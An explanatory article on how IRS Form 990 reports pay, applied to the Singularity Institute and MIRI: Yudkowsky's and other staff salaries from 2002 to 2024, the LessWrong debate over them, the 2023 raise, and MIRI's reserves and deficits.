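# Staff Pay at the Singularity Institute and MIRI as Reported on IRS Form 990

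## What does a Form 990 show about pay, and what does it leave out?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US charity that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and it took its present name in 2013. Each year it must send a Form 990 to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and let the public read it. Most US charities must file the full form if they have at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets, and MIRI is well past both thresholds. Its *Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) lists 28 employees, $6.5 million in spending and $15.2 million in net assets.

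Form 990 lists the names and pay of a charity's leaders and some of its best-paid staff. Donors and critics who argue about MIRI's salaries mostly rely on these figures, which are easy to misread.

### Who appears in Part VII

Part VII of Form 990 lists pay by name. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a charity must list every current officer and director, including those it doesn't pay. The people who run the organisation and manage its money count as officers, whatever their titles. The charity must also list its "key employees" and, of the other staff who earned more than $100,000, the five highest paid. Some former officers and staff also appear if the charity still pays them above a set amount.

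A key employee must earn more than $150,000 and also have influence over the whole organisation comparable to an officer's, run a part that makes up at least 10% of it, or control at least 10% of its budget, capital spending or payroll. The charity lists at most 20 such people. In an IRS example, a cardiologist who heads a department bringing in more than 10% of a hospital's income is a key employee, while a radiologist who manages nobody is not. At a research charity, a researcher with no management duties can be listed only in one of the five places for other highly paid employees, so a researcher who ranks sixth in that group is left out even on $200,000.

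Each person's money then falls into three columns:

- Column D holds reportable compensation, which is what "pay" means from here on. For an employee it is the larger of two wage figures on the yearly W-2 tax form. For a contractor it is the fee on a 1099 form.
- Column E holds pay from related organisations, such as a parent or subsidiary. MIRI entered zero there for everyone in 2024.
- Column F holds other compensation, chiefly the employer's retirement contributions and untaxed health cover. The charity may leave out certain smaller benefits, such as life insurance or childcare help, when the item is worth less than $10,000.

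These pay figures always cover a calendar year, even at a charity whose accounts run from July to June. MIRI's accounting year is the calendar year, so its pay and expense figures cover the same twelve months. Comparisons with returns from before 2008 need more care because the IRS redesigned the form for that year. In its *Form 990 Filing Tips*, the IRS warned that the reporting of executive pay had "changed significantly from 2007 and prior years".

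When a listed person's three columns add up to more than $150,000, the charity must also complete Schedule J, which divides pay into base salary, bonus and other payments, and lists retirement money separately from untaxed benefits. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule J (Form 990)* (2024) do not allow the exemption for small benefits that applies in Part VII, so a person's total can be higher on Schedule J without either figure being wrong.

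Schedule J also has checkboxes for how the charity set its top manager's pay, such as by using a compensation committee, an outside consultant, a salary survey or other charities' Forms 990. According to the IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements*, this question covers only the top management official. At MIRI that is the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, whose 2024 pay was $241,531. The boxes therefore don't show how MIRI set Yudkowsky's pay, which was about two and a half times as much.

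### What counts as reasonable pay

US law sets no fixed limit on a charity's salaries, although a tax can apply when a charity pays someone more than $1 million in a year. Pay must generally be reasonable, which Treasury regulations define as what similar enterprises, taxable or tax-exempt, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Because this definition includes taxable enterprises, a charity can compare its salaries with those at companies.

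If a charity gives an insider more than the work is worth, the surplus is an "excess benefit". Insiders are people with substantial influence over the organisation, including its directors and chief executive. Section 4958 of the tax code taxes the recipient at 25% of the excess initially, and at 200% if the person doesn't repay it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a tax.

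A board can protect itself in advance by taking three steps:

1. People with no conflict of interest approve the pay.
2. They rely on comparability data, meaning evidence of what similar organisations pay for similar jobs.
3. They record the decision and their reasons at the time.

A board that does all this earns a "rebuttable presumption" that the pay is reasonable, and the IRS must then produce evidence to overturn it. On Form 990, the charity reports whether it followed these steps and describes the process in Schedule O, the attachment for written explanations.

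Under the IRS instructions, a director may not help set the pay of someone who directs that director's work, and two directors may not approve each other's pay. MIRI reported five voting board members in 2024, three of them independent, so it had enough members to set the chair's salary without involving its staff.

The yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence than it looks. One question covers the top manager and a second covers all other officers and key employees, but a charity may answer yes to the second question if it used the full process for just one of them. The IRS therefore expects charities to name the posts and the year of the last review on Schedule O. MIRI's 2024 entry mentions salary comparison data, a board vote and recusals, but doesn't name the posts, the year or the organisations used for comparison. It tells a donor that the board reports following a sound procedure, but the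 donor cannot check whether the data supported the salaries.

### MIRI's 2024 return

MIRI listed fifteen people in Part VII for 2024. Blake Borgeson, the secretary, and board members Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans received nothing. The other twelve are listed below in order of total pay.

| Name | Title | Column D | Column F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Chair, head researcher | $599,970 | $12,018 | $611,988 |
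| Scott Garrabrant | Employee | $296,735 | $222,834 | $519,569 |
| Abram Demski | Employee | $169,915 | $132,111 | $302,026 |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive | $241,531 | $19,004 | $260,535 |
| Benya Fallenstein | Research fellow | $239,947 | $11,351 | $251,298 |
| Nate Soares | President | $236,614 | $10,635 | $247,249 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Employee | $219,947 | $8,926 | $228,873 |
| Gretta Duleba | Employee | $199,959 | $13,144 | $213,103 |
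| Alexander Vermeer | Deputy chief executive, COO | $195,717 | $17,167 | $212,884 |
| Duncan Sabien | Employee | $167,269 | $28,751 | $196,020 |
| Robert Bensinger | Employee | $159,868 | $18,704 | $178,572 |
| Jimmy Rintjema | Treasurer, CFO | $0 | $117,221 | $117,221 |

Yudkowsky's row lists $599,970 in pay and a total of $611,988 with benefits. Schedule J has the same figures and doesn't split the pay between salary and bonus.

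Most entries in column F are between about $9,000 and $29,000, as one would expect for retirement and health contributions, but Garrabrant's is $222,834 and Demski's is $132,111. MIRI left the explanatory part of Schedule J blank, so there is no reason on the return for these two amounts. Yudkowsky is about $303,000 ahead of the next person in column D alone, but only about $92,000 ahead in total compensation.

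Rintjema's row is misleading in a different way. It shows no pay in column D for MIRI's finance chief and $117,221 in column F, which a reader could mistake for benefits. In Schedule F, where charities report their activities abroad, MIRI lists the same amount for one person in North America outside the United States, who provides bookkeeping, budgeting, human resources and other administrative services as an independent contractor. The entry is unnamed, but the amount and duties match, so the money is almost certainly a fee for work. Under IRS instructions, charities should report cash pay to foreign persons in column D when the usual tax forms do not apply. If that describes Rintjema, MIRI used the wrong column. It also reported $84,807 for Rintjema in column F in 2023.

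Part VII lists $10,635 of other compensation for Soares, but Schedule J lists $30,635. MIRI's column F total of $611,866 is correct only with the smaller number, and Soares's Schedule J total of $267,249 only with the larger, so neither figure is an addition error. The difference seems more likely to come from a mistyped first digit than from the exemption for small benefits. Each exempt item must be worth less than $10,000, so it would take at least three, adding up to exactly $20,000, to explain the higher figure on Schedule J. The discrepancy is about 8% of Soares's package and does not affect the $236,614 of pay.

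The easiest pay figure to find is also the one most likely to mislead a donor. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's free database of charity returns, lists MIRI's "executive compensation" as $3,132,826 in 2024 and $1,312,328 in 2023. These figures appear to show that executives' pay more than doubled in a year.

Line 5 of Part IX, the form's table of expenses, covers the pay and benefits of key employees as well as officers and directors. MIRI's line 5 total more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, mostly because it counted more people. The five paid leaders (Yudkowsky, Bourgon, Soares, Vermeer and Rintjema) received $1,211,013 in 2023 and $1,449,877 in 2024, counting columns D and F of Part VII, an increase of about 20%. Their pay was close to the line 5 total in 2023 but less than half of it in 2024. All the rows in Part VII for 2024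 add up to $3,339,338, so line 5 must include most of the other staff listed there.

Other lines in the return support this. As "executive compensation" rose, "other salaries and wages" fell from $2,810,326 to $1,173,478. MIRI's total staff costs, including benefits and payroll taxes, rose less than 3%, from $4,760,716 to $4,895,175. MIRI probably began treating several researchers as key employees, which would move their pay from the second line to the first. The return also lists seven people who are neither officers nor directors. Only five of them can be listed simply for being the highest paid of the remaining staff, which suggests that the others were key employees.

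### What the form leaves out

The form omits individual pay for most of the staff. MIRI employed 28 people at some point in 2024 and gave pay figures for eleven of them, plus Rintjema. It also reported that fifteen people received more than $100,000 each. Only eleven of the people in Part VII have column D pay above that level, so four others had six-figure pay but are not named. Part VII can't be used to work out a typical MIRI salary, because it lists only leaders and the highest-paid staff.

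The IRS does not require a charity to explain a raise, so MIRI did not have to say why Yudkowsky's pay roughly tripled between 2022 and 2023. A new role, a market adjustment, back pay or a one-off board decision could all produce the same number in column D. Schedule J can narrow the possibilities when a charity reports bonus and salary separately, but a single figure is consistent with several of them.

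The form is also a poor guide to whether the work was worth the money. The only measure of effort beside each name is an estimate of weekly hours. MIRI describes its programmes in a separate part, which for 2024 mentioned papers on AI evaluations and on verifying international agreements, and media appearances such as one on PBS News Hour. It did not have to connect this work to particular people or salaries. A donor who wants to judge value for money has to look at the research and public work directly.

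If a charity knows that an unrelated person or organisation has paid a listed individual for work done for the charity, the IRS instructions generally require it to report the payment as its own compensation, even if the payer calls it a grant or a contribution. There is an exception for someone whose regular employer keeps paying them while they volunteer. The rule does not cover a personal gift that is not payment for services to the charity. Part VII therefore shows what people earned for their work at MIRI, not their whole income. This limit is relevant to a gift to Yudkowsky that has since become part of the argument over his salary.

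## What did the Singularity Institute pay up to 2012, and how did it defend its salaries?

From 2002 to 2005, SIAI paid Yudkowsky through grants for artificial intelligence research instead of a salary. It noted on its returns that no "public funds" went into the grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. The charity was tiny, finishing 2004 with about $32,450. In 2006 it began reporting its officers' pay as salary, and their combined pay rose sharply.

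Much of this history comes from Brandon Reinhart, a member of LessWrong, the online rationality forum that SIAI founded. Reinhart had no connection with SIAI and had never donated to it, but was considering it. In April 2011 Reinhart downloaded SIAI's returns for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and posted a rough draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), for readers to correct. A fuller version, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), followed.

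Few other sources say what named individuals were paid in these years. SIAI filed Form 990-EZ, a shorter return for small charities, for 2002 to 2004 and for 2008. ProPublica has extracted no figures from returns before 2010 and no names from those before 2014, although the *Transparency and Financials* page on MIRI's website lists returns going back to 2000.

Donations also rose sharply in 2006, and by 2007 three large donors were giving a total of $323,000. Part of the jump in officer pay may have come from reclassifying grants as salary. The officers' total pay then fell each year until 2009. Reinhart took this as a sign of careful management, with more of the money going to programmes.

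But Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008, while total officer pay was falling. The total can fall when an officer leaves or serves for only part of a year, and Reinhart's draft had a note that the pay graph still needed to reflect how long each officer had served. The decline is therefore weak evidence that SIAI was paying any individual less.

### Thirteen months of pay in 2009

SIAI listed Yudkowsky at $95,550 for 2009 and Michael Vassar, its president, at $52,083. In the programme section of the return, SIAI also put $83,934 beside an entry about Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and Reinhart's draft at first treated this as a payment on top of his salary. Yudkowsky replied that there had been only the standard salary, and that $84,000 sounded right for it. Reinhart realised that the programme figures count some of the same money a second time, apologised, and corrected the draft.

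Yudkowsky still thought the remaining $95,550 was too high. Yudkowsky said from memory that the payroll firm, Paychex, had paid the January 2010 salary in the 2009 tax year, and believed the actual salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. Yudkowsky later added that the payment had gone out on December 31 instead of January 1, and a colleague remembered discussing the error with the chief operating officer. If so, the return correctly reported the wages SIAI paid in 2009, but the figure was higher than Yudkowsky's yearly salary.

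The numbers fit this account well. Dividing $95,550 by thirteen gives exactly $7,350 a month, or $88,200 a year. Reinhart's draft put Yudkowsky's 2009 raise at 7.8%, which implies he was paid about $88,600 in 2008. That is within $500 of the adjusted 2009 figure, so almost all of the apparent raise disappears. Removing the earlier 20% raise gives roughly $74,000 for 2007.

SIAI gave a lower figure to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors. In February 2011 its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, interviewed SIAI staff and noted these salaries:

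- Eliezer Yudkowsky: $80,000
- Michael Vassar: $60,000
- Amy Willey, chief operating officer: about $50,000
- Anna Salamon, who worked on getting SIAI's ideas into academia: $36,000

Two researchers and the head of the visiting fellows programme received $1,500 a month plus room and board. Other fellows received only room and board.

Karnofsky described the financial figures as rough estimates, and at least one was well off. SIAI staff put total expenses at around $500,000 a year, but the 2010 return lists $644,669. The $80,000 for Yudkowsky may also be imprecise, or it could result from the payroll error. Eleven months at $7,350 comes to $80,850, so if SIAI staff took the number from Yudkowsky's 2010 wages, they would have arrived at about $80,000 without any cut in salary. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two figures.

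Reinhart saw that the payroll explanation could be tested, since the 2010 return should show only eleven months of pay. ProPublica's data for 2010 can't settle it because they give only a combined $201,200 for officers, and one month of Yudkowsky's pay is too small to pick out of that total without knowing exactly what the other officers earned. A figure near $80,850 on Yudkowsky's own line in Part VII of the 2010 return would support the explanation, and one near $88,200 would count against it.

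Vassar's $52,083 may not be an ordinary year's salary either. It equals ten months' pay at $62,500 a year, a rate close to what SIAI told GiveWell, or twelve and a half months' pay at $50,000 a year.

### Officer pay from 2010 to 2012

Reinhart praised SIAI for reducing officer pay while its programmes grew, but officer pay rose in the next two returns. The 2009 entries for Yudkowsky and Vassar total $147,633, and officer pay was almost twice that in 2011. The comparison is approximate because the later totals can include benefits and additional people.

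| Year | Officers' pay | Other salaries | Total expenses | Both pay lines as share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $201,200 | $0 | $644,669 | 31% |
| 2011 | $293,547 | $27,083 | $955,744 | 34% |
| 2012 | $239,592 | $188,729 | $1,314,099 | 33% |

Officer pay fell by 18% in 2012, but other salaries rose by far more. Together they more than doubled in two years and stayed at about a third of spending. SIAI was growing quickly, and the totals alone don't show whether it was also paying each person more.

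The best evidence on individual pay at the end of this period comes from the staff. Luke Muehlhauser, who led SIAI after Vassar, reported on LessWrong earning $48,000 a year for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour. Most staff were earning $36,000 a year when Muehlhauser joined.

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that the organisation had never paid anyone more than $99,000 in one year. He is identifiable as the author because the comment refers to the misplaced month of pay as "my salary". The colleague who confirmed the payroll error suspected that the $99,000 ceiling was also right, but had not looked it up. None of the named figures above exceeds it, and the highest is the inflated $95,550. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that Peter Thiel, the investor who was SIAI's largest donor, gave on the condition that no employee earn more than $100,000. That would explain a ceiling of $99,000,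 though the report is second-hand.

### The argument on LessWrong

Reinhart had expected Yudkowsky to earn about $70,000, a programmer's salary with a discount for working at a charity. The real figure was "slightly more", and Reinhart wasn't sure what amount would have been too much. Reinhart compared Yudkowsky with professional software developers and concluded that Yudkowsky could earn "a fair amount more" in private industry. Reinhart decided to donate more than originally planned, but complained in the draft that SIAI did not explain how it reviewed performance or adjusted salaries.

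Several readers doubted the comparison with developers. One had seen no sign that Yudkowsky's programming was especially good, but thought $95,000 was probably reasonable because SIAI wanted Yudkowsky to be content and to stay. Someone with experience in finance answered that a hedge fund or bank would easily pay that much to a person who knew some mathematics, probably even without a degree. Another suggestion was to ask what Yudkowsky would be earning after working as a programmer for as long as SIAI had existed, since ten years at a charity had kept Yudkowsky from gaining that experience.

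The disagreement is partly about what a comparison with market salaries is meant to show. In a negotiation, an outside offer matters if the employee might take it. Nobody in the discussion seems to have thought that Yudkowsky was about to leave for a software company, so comparing his pay with a developer's is weak evidence of the least SIAI could have paid him. The comparison is better evidence that his salary was fair, because it suggests that he was giving up income to work there. It is still imprecise, since Reinhart cited no salary survey or particular job.

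Other commenters thought SIAI paid each person roughly the minimum they needed to stay effective, and that some people needed more than others. That would explain the gap between Yudkowsky's and Vassar's pay. But when one reader suggested that Yudkowsky's salary had to cover two people, another replied that paying staff according to their households was questionable and probably illegal.

Yudkowsky said publicly that his salary paid for a large air-conditioned home and healthy food for two people in an expensive region, and that he saved nothing for retirement. When a small donor asked a follow-up question about the household, he refused to say more: "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish."

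Many people in the thread thought the salaries were low for the San Francisco Bay Area. One had friends there who advised against taking a programming job for less than $90,000. Another estimated that Yudkowsky's $95,550 left just under $50,000 after tax. This is probably too low, because the estimate first deducted a quarter for benefits, which figures from wage forms mostly exclude already. Yudkowsky's pay had been criticized as too high, but a commenter thought Vassar's $52,000 was not much in San Francisco, New York "Or North Dakota, for that matter." Someone replied that this is what happens when a charity is short of money, unless SIAI was overspending on something else.

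Reinhart suggested that SIAI leave the Bay Area for "a cheaper part of the planet", where below-market salaries would go further. One reader proposed keeping a full-time networker in California and moving the researchers, but another objected that splitting the group would make it harder to work together. In a later exchange under the draft, a critic argued that SIAI mostly produced philosophical writing, employed few computer scientists and relied on a handful of rich donors who could travel. A defender answered that donors like to meet the people they fund. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had moved from Florida to San Francisco in about 2007 and began receiving donations and grants in the millions a year or two later.

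One charity's experience doesn't prove that the move caused the donations, but SIAI's dependence on a few donors made relocation a risky way to save money. The four salaries in Karnofsky's notes add up to $226,000. Halving them would have saved $113,000 a year, while Thiel alone had given $250,000 over the previous year. If leaving California carried even a moderate chance of losing Thiel's support, staying made more financial sense. The critic's case holds only if donors like Thiel didn't care where SIAI was, and neither side had direct evidence about that.

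The most personal objection was that Yudkowsky urged other people to donate while drawing one of the larger salaries at SIAI. A reader who earned less than Yudkowsky wondered how much he gave away. Someone replied that people who work for the charity they most want to support can give by taking less pay, down to the point where further cuts would make them less effective. The later critic used this argument against Yudkowsky, saying that a lower salary would free money for more staff and research, and that someone who believed the survival of humanity might depend on this work could surely manage with a smaller home.

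### The "critical path" defence

Yudkowsky gave his main answer in the comments on Reinhart's finished analysis. He wrote that he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission", and that a smaller income would mean spending time and energy on getting by. In project planning, a delay to any task on the critical path delays the whole project. He added that future intergalactic civilisations would look back on saving money on his pay as "incredibly stupid", and that SIAI's board tried to avoid decisions of that kind.

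One reader called this explanation entirely reasonable. Another thought it showed a self-importance that would make sense only if a future being were going to torture people for not doing enough to bring about the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Critics were right that the tone was self-important, but the basic argument doesn't depend on intergalactic civilisations. Any employer can lose money by underpaying someone whose time is scarce, if that person spends working hours on chores. The argument assumes that Yudkowsky's time was highly valuable, which outsiders had reason to question. Karnofsky accepted much of SIAI's view of the dangers of AI but still doubted that its specific work would help.

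Suppose SIAI had cut Yudkowsky's salary by $18,000, a year's stipend for one of its researchers before room and board. According to Reinhart's draft, Yudkowsky worked 60 hours a week, so $88,200 a year was about $28 an hour. If an hour of Yudkowsky's work was worth only what SIAI paid for it, losing about 12 working hours a week would have cancelled out the savings. If an hour was worth ten times as much, losing a little over one hour a week would have done so. Yudkowsky did not estimate either the hours that would be lost or their value.

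The defence shows that pay can be too low, but not what salary would have been too low for Yudkowsky. The same reasoning would support $70,000, $88,000 or $150,000, depending on one's assumptions. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of SIAI's payroll, since Vassar ran the organisation on about $60,000 and Salamon worked there on $36,000, in the same expensive region. Either they could live on less without losing much time, or SIAI was wasting their time to save money.

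Muehlhauser later used the same argument to defend a salary of $48,000. On lower pay, Muehlhauser wrote, a visit to the eye doctor would mean an hour and a half on buses each way instead of a taxi ride. Critics replied that Muehlhauser had left out that SIAI could hire more people if it paid them much less, though their average quality might fall. Muehlhauser answered that a lower salary would mean having to quit, and that SIAI could hardly buy useful work more cheaply elsewhere.

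A sympathetic commenter thought the taxi argument was a rationalisation that SIAI didn't need. The commenter argued that even people who care about a cause want a life outside work, and that most will accept somewhat less money for a job that does good, but not vastly less. On this view, SIAI should pay whatever it took to recruit and keep the staff it needed. This is a more modest defence than Yudkowsky's, and a board can check it against the offers candidates turn down and the reasons people give for leaving.

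## What has MIRI reported paying since 2013?

By 2014 MIRI was paying Yudkowsky $103,120 a year, more than the $99,000 ceiling he described, and in 2024 it paid him $599,970. Most of the increase came in 2023, when his pay tripled after growing by about 8% a year until 2022.

ProPublica has names and amounts from 2014 onwards, but for 2013 it has only a total of $221,132 for the officers. Two people under Yudkowsky's $99,000 ceiling would have earned at most $198,000 before benefits, so MIRI probably had a third paid officer that year. The latest available return with pay by name is for 2024, which MIRI signed in November 2025. MIRI also signed its 2018 and 2022 returns in the November after the year they cover, so the 2025 return may appear soon.

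The table gives reportable compensation (column D). Yudkowsky was a director and the secretary until 2022, then chair and head researcher. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until 2015. Nate Soares succeeded him and took the title of president in 2021. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer and treasurer until 2022, and has been chief executive since 2023.

| Year | Yudkowsky | Muehlhauser / Soares | Bourgon | Highest-paid other employee | Total expenses | Yudkowsky's pay as share of expenses |
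|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $103,120 | Muehlhauser $67,000 | not listed | none over $100,000 | $947,787 | 10.9% |
| 2015 | $112,040 | Muehlhauser $27,083; Soares $66,250 | not listed | none over $100,000 | $1,652,563 | 6.8% |
| 2016 | $122,490 | Soares $70,000 | $76,394 | none over $100,000 | $1,764,736 | 6.9% |
| 2017 | $125,000 | Soares $70,000 | $79,411 | none over $100,000 | $2,123,167 | 5.9% |
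| 2018 | $125,000 | Soares $93,333 | $78,891 | Edward Kmett $221,795 | $3,660,550 | 3.4% |
| 2019 | $147,697 | Soares $128,290 | $98,138 | Edward Kmett $428,513 | $6,050,067 | 2.4% |
| 2020 | $149,829 | Soares $129,935 | $99,896 | Edward Kmett $399,839 | $7,715,556 | 1.9% |
| 2021 | $166,490 | Soares $129,916 | $108,186 | Edward Kmett $599,902 | $6,805,494 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | $188,233 | Soares $166,575 | $146,510 | Scott Worley $277,830 | $5,329,275 | 3.5% |
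| 2023 | $573,477 | Soares $206,615 | $149,883 | Benya Fallenstein $239,954 | $6,882,810 | 8.3% |
| 2024 | $599,970 | Soares $236,614 | $241,531 | Scott Garrabrant $296,735 | $6,508,701 | 9.2% |

### Low salaries up to 2017

MIRI reported eight employees in 2014, and Yudkowsky was the only one who earned more than $100,000. He was still the only one in 2017. The people running the organisation earned much less. Muehlhauser received $67,000 in 2014, up from $48,000 in the SIAI years. His $27,083 for 2015 equals five months' pay at $65,000 a year. Soares earned $70,000 as executive director in both 2016 and 2017, less than Bourgon earned as chief operating officer.

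Money was tight for most of this period. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, reviewed MIRI in 2016 and found that it had a budget of about $2 million a year and reserves of $2.4 to $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 instead because it doubted the value of MIRI's main research. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 to $4 million and two years of reserves, he would not spend additional time on fundraising.

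But in 2017 MIRI took in $5.9 million and spent $2.1 million, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why Soares's pay stayed at $70,000 and Yudkowsky's rose by only 2%. Spending jumped in 2018, but Yudkowsky's pay didn't change. Much of the new money went to new staff, some of whom earned far more than MIRI's leaders.

### Engineers and researchers at the top, 2018 to 2022

MIRI had 26 employees in 2018. Edward Kmett, a software engineer known for his work on the programming language Haskell, was the best paid, at $221,795. Another employee, Nicolas Tarleton, earned $104,917, also more than Soares.

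Kmett's pay nearly doubled in 2019 and reached $599,902 in 2021. In each year from 2019 to 2021, he earned more than Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon combined. His four years of reported pay total $1.65 million, compared with $1.24 million for Yudkowsky over the nine years from 2014 to 2022.

Kmett was the extreme case, but other staff were also ahead of Yudkowsky. Five employees earned more than he did in 2020:

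- Edward Kmett: $399,839
- Scott Worley: $277,538
- Jeremy Schlatter: $179,933
- Blake Jones: $171,089
- Evan Hubinger: $149,942, which was $113 more than Yudkowsky

Kmett, Worley and Jason Gross were paid more than him in 2021. Kmett is not on the 2022 list, so he had either left or was earning much less. The three highest-paid people on that list were Worley, Gross and Benya Fallenstein.

MIRI hired Kmett during a change in its research. In its 2018 return, it reported speeding up work on new directions, such as low-level foundations for optimisation and experiments on problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also reported progress on "supporting infrastructure" for this work. Some of that sounds like a job for experienced programmers, whom technology companies also want to hire. This may help explain Kmett's salary, but it is an inference,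 because MIRI gave him no title beyond "employee" and no reason for the amount.

In 2014, 2018 and 2022, MIRI described how it set its leaders' pay in almost the same words. The board looked at what "similarly situated organizations" paid similarly qualified people in comparable jobs. That description covers only leaders and key employees, and in 2018 MIRI reported Kmett and Tarleton among its other highly paid staff. MIRI therefore reported that the board had checked Soares's $93,333 against comparable salaries, but did not explain how it had set Kmett's $221,795.

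### The 2023 raise

Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, and by another 5% in 2024. In 2023, Yudkowsky also replaced Edwin Evans, an unpaid director, as MIRI's chair, and Bourgon became chief executive.

New titles alone are a poor explanation for a raise this large. Bourgon's pay rose only 2% in the first year as chief executive, and Soares's rose 24%. Yudkowsky earned nearly four times as much as the chief executive in 2023. The ratio fell to about two and a half in 2024 because Bourgon's pay rose 61%.

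The exact amounts suggest that Yudkowsky was receiving a regular salary of $600,000. His reported $599,970 is slightly below a round number, like many figures on MIRI's returns, including $149,942 for Hubinger in 2020, $239,954 for Fallenstein in 2023 and $199,959 for Gretta Duleba in 2024. If MIRI had raised Yudkowsky's salary to $600,000 in late January 2023 and paid him at the 2022 rate until then, he would have received about $573,000 that year, very close to the reported figure. This is a reconstruction, but it fits both years better than a bonus or back pay, which would be unlikely to produce almost the same total twice. Kmett's $599,902 in 2021 is also just under $600,000, so MIRI had probably paid a salary of this size before.

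In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, MIRI no longer refers to similarly situated organisations when describing how it sets pay. It reports instead that the board received "industry salary comparison data". If that means pay at AI companies, it could account for much higher salaries, but "industry" might just as well mean the charity sector. MIRI had also changed the accounting firm that prepares its returns since 2022, and the new phrase may be the firm's own.

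The hours reported on the returns make the raise look even bigger. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page on a site that republishes charity returns, lists him at 60 hours a week until 2022 and 40 from 2023. If those hours are right, his pay rose from about $60 an hour to $276. But Soares's hours also fell from 60 to 40 that year, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*, which suggests that MIRI or its accountants had started reporting hours differently. The hours are unreliable estimates anyway. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research* page, in its filing data for 2022, lists Duncan Sabien as earning $158,459 for one hour a week, which must be a mistake.

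For 2024, MIRI reported unexplained "other compensation" of $222,834 for Scott Garrabrant and $132,111 for Abram Demski. Unexplained amounts this large do not appear on the earlier returns. Excluding the finance chief's contractor fees, nobody else named since 2014 has had more than $28,751 in this column in any year, and Garrabrant's figure for 2023 was $26,856.

### Yudkowsky's pay compared with MIRI's size

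Yudkowsky's pay was about 11% of MIRI's expenses in 2014 and 9% in 2024, even though it was almost six times as high in 2024. The 2014 share is a misleading starting point because MIRI spent less than $1 million that year, so almost any full-time salary would have been a noticeable share of its expenses.

The change after 2022 is more informative, because MIRI was by then an established organisation with 32 employees. In 2023 its expenses rose by 29% while Yudkowsky's pay tripled, so his pay went from 3.5% of expenses to 8.3%. MIRI paid him $2.41 million from 2014 to 2024, nearly half of it ($1.17 million) in the last two years.

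Yudkowsky's pay can also be compared with that of his colleagues. The figures below are MIRI's total staff costs minus his pay and benefits, divided by the number of other employees.

| Year | Yudkowsky, pay and benefits | Average cost of each other employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $113,371 | about $55,000 |
| 2018 | $138,189 | about $85,000 |
| 2022 | $198,159 | about $125,000 |
| 2024 | $611,988 | about $159,000 |

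The averages are crude, since they include payroll taxes and count people who worked for only part of the year. Between 2014 and 2022, the average cost of employing one of Yudkowsky's colleagues more than doubled, while his own package grew by 75%. Over the next two years, the average rose by 27% and his package tripled. That raise did much more than make up for the slower growth of the previous eight years. If his package had grown at the same rate as the average since 2014, it would have been about $330,000 in 2024.

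Civic Intelligence also compares each charity's highest pay with that of other charities of similar size. MIRI ranked above 75% of its group in 2014 and above 93% in 2024. Its savings put it in the group of $10 million to $25 million charities in 2024, though its revenue that year was only $1.5 million. Because the groups mix charities from every field, the ranking is a rough sign that MIRI's top salary had become unusual, but it can't show what an AI researcher should earn.

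### Paying salaries out of savings

MIRI could afford higher salaries mainly because it took in $25.6 million in 2021, more than three times its revenue in any other year since 2010. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is first on MIRI's list of its largest donors.

It has spent more than it received in every year since.

| Year | Revenue | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
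|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.8 million | +$0.1 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | +$18.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | −$3.4 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.9 million | −$5.0 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | −$5.0 million | $15.2 million |

At the end of 2021, MIRI had enough money to last more than four years at the rate it was then spending. By the end of 2024, it had enough for a little over two. Contributions fell to $595,907 in 2024, about $4,000 less than Yudkowsky's pay.

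That comparison makes MIRI's position look worse than it was. A charity normally counts a large gift as revenue when it receives the money, even if the donor wants it spent over several years, and then reports deficits as it spends the gift. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows that a fund donors had reserved for later periods shrank by exactly $2.5 million during the year. So about half of the 2024 deficit was money that donors had meant MIRI to spend gradually. The auditors also report a smaller loss for the year, $4.4 million, because they count $558,102 in unrealised investment gains that Form 990 leaves out of revenue.

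Yudkowsky's raise was not the main cause of the deficits either. If MIRI had paid him his 2022 salary in 2024, it would have spent about $412,000 less and cut the deficit by 8%. The rest of the deficit came from the gap between roughly $6 million in other spending and $1.5 million in revenue.

The accounts for 2025 are already public, but they don't list individuals' pay. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, total salaries fell by 10% to $3.9 million, although overall expenses rose to $7.7 million. Outreach salaries rose above research salaries, with $1.8 million going to outreach and $1.3 million to research. Revenue recovered to $4.6 million, and MIRI finished the year with $12.4 million, enough for about 19 months at the 2025 rate of spending.

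## Is Yudkowsky's pay of about $600,000 justified?

MIRI's board set the salary, and MIRI has published little about its reasons. Under the procedure described in MIRI's 2024 return, directors with a conflict of interest stayed out of both the discussion and the vote. MIRI has no committee that can act for the board, so the other directors made the decision.

Yudkowsky chairs the board, so his recusal from decisions about his own pay is important. The three independent directors could set his salary without him. They are probably Blake Borgeson, Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans, who are unpaid.

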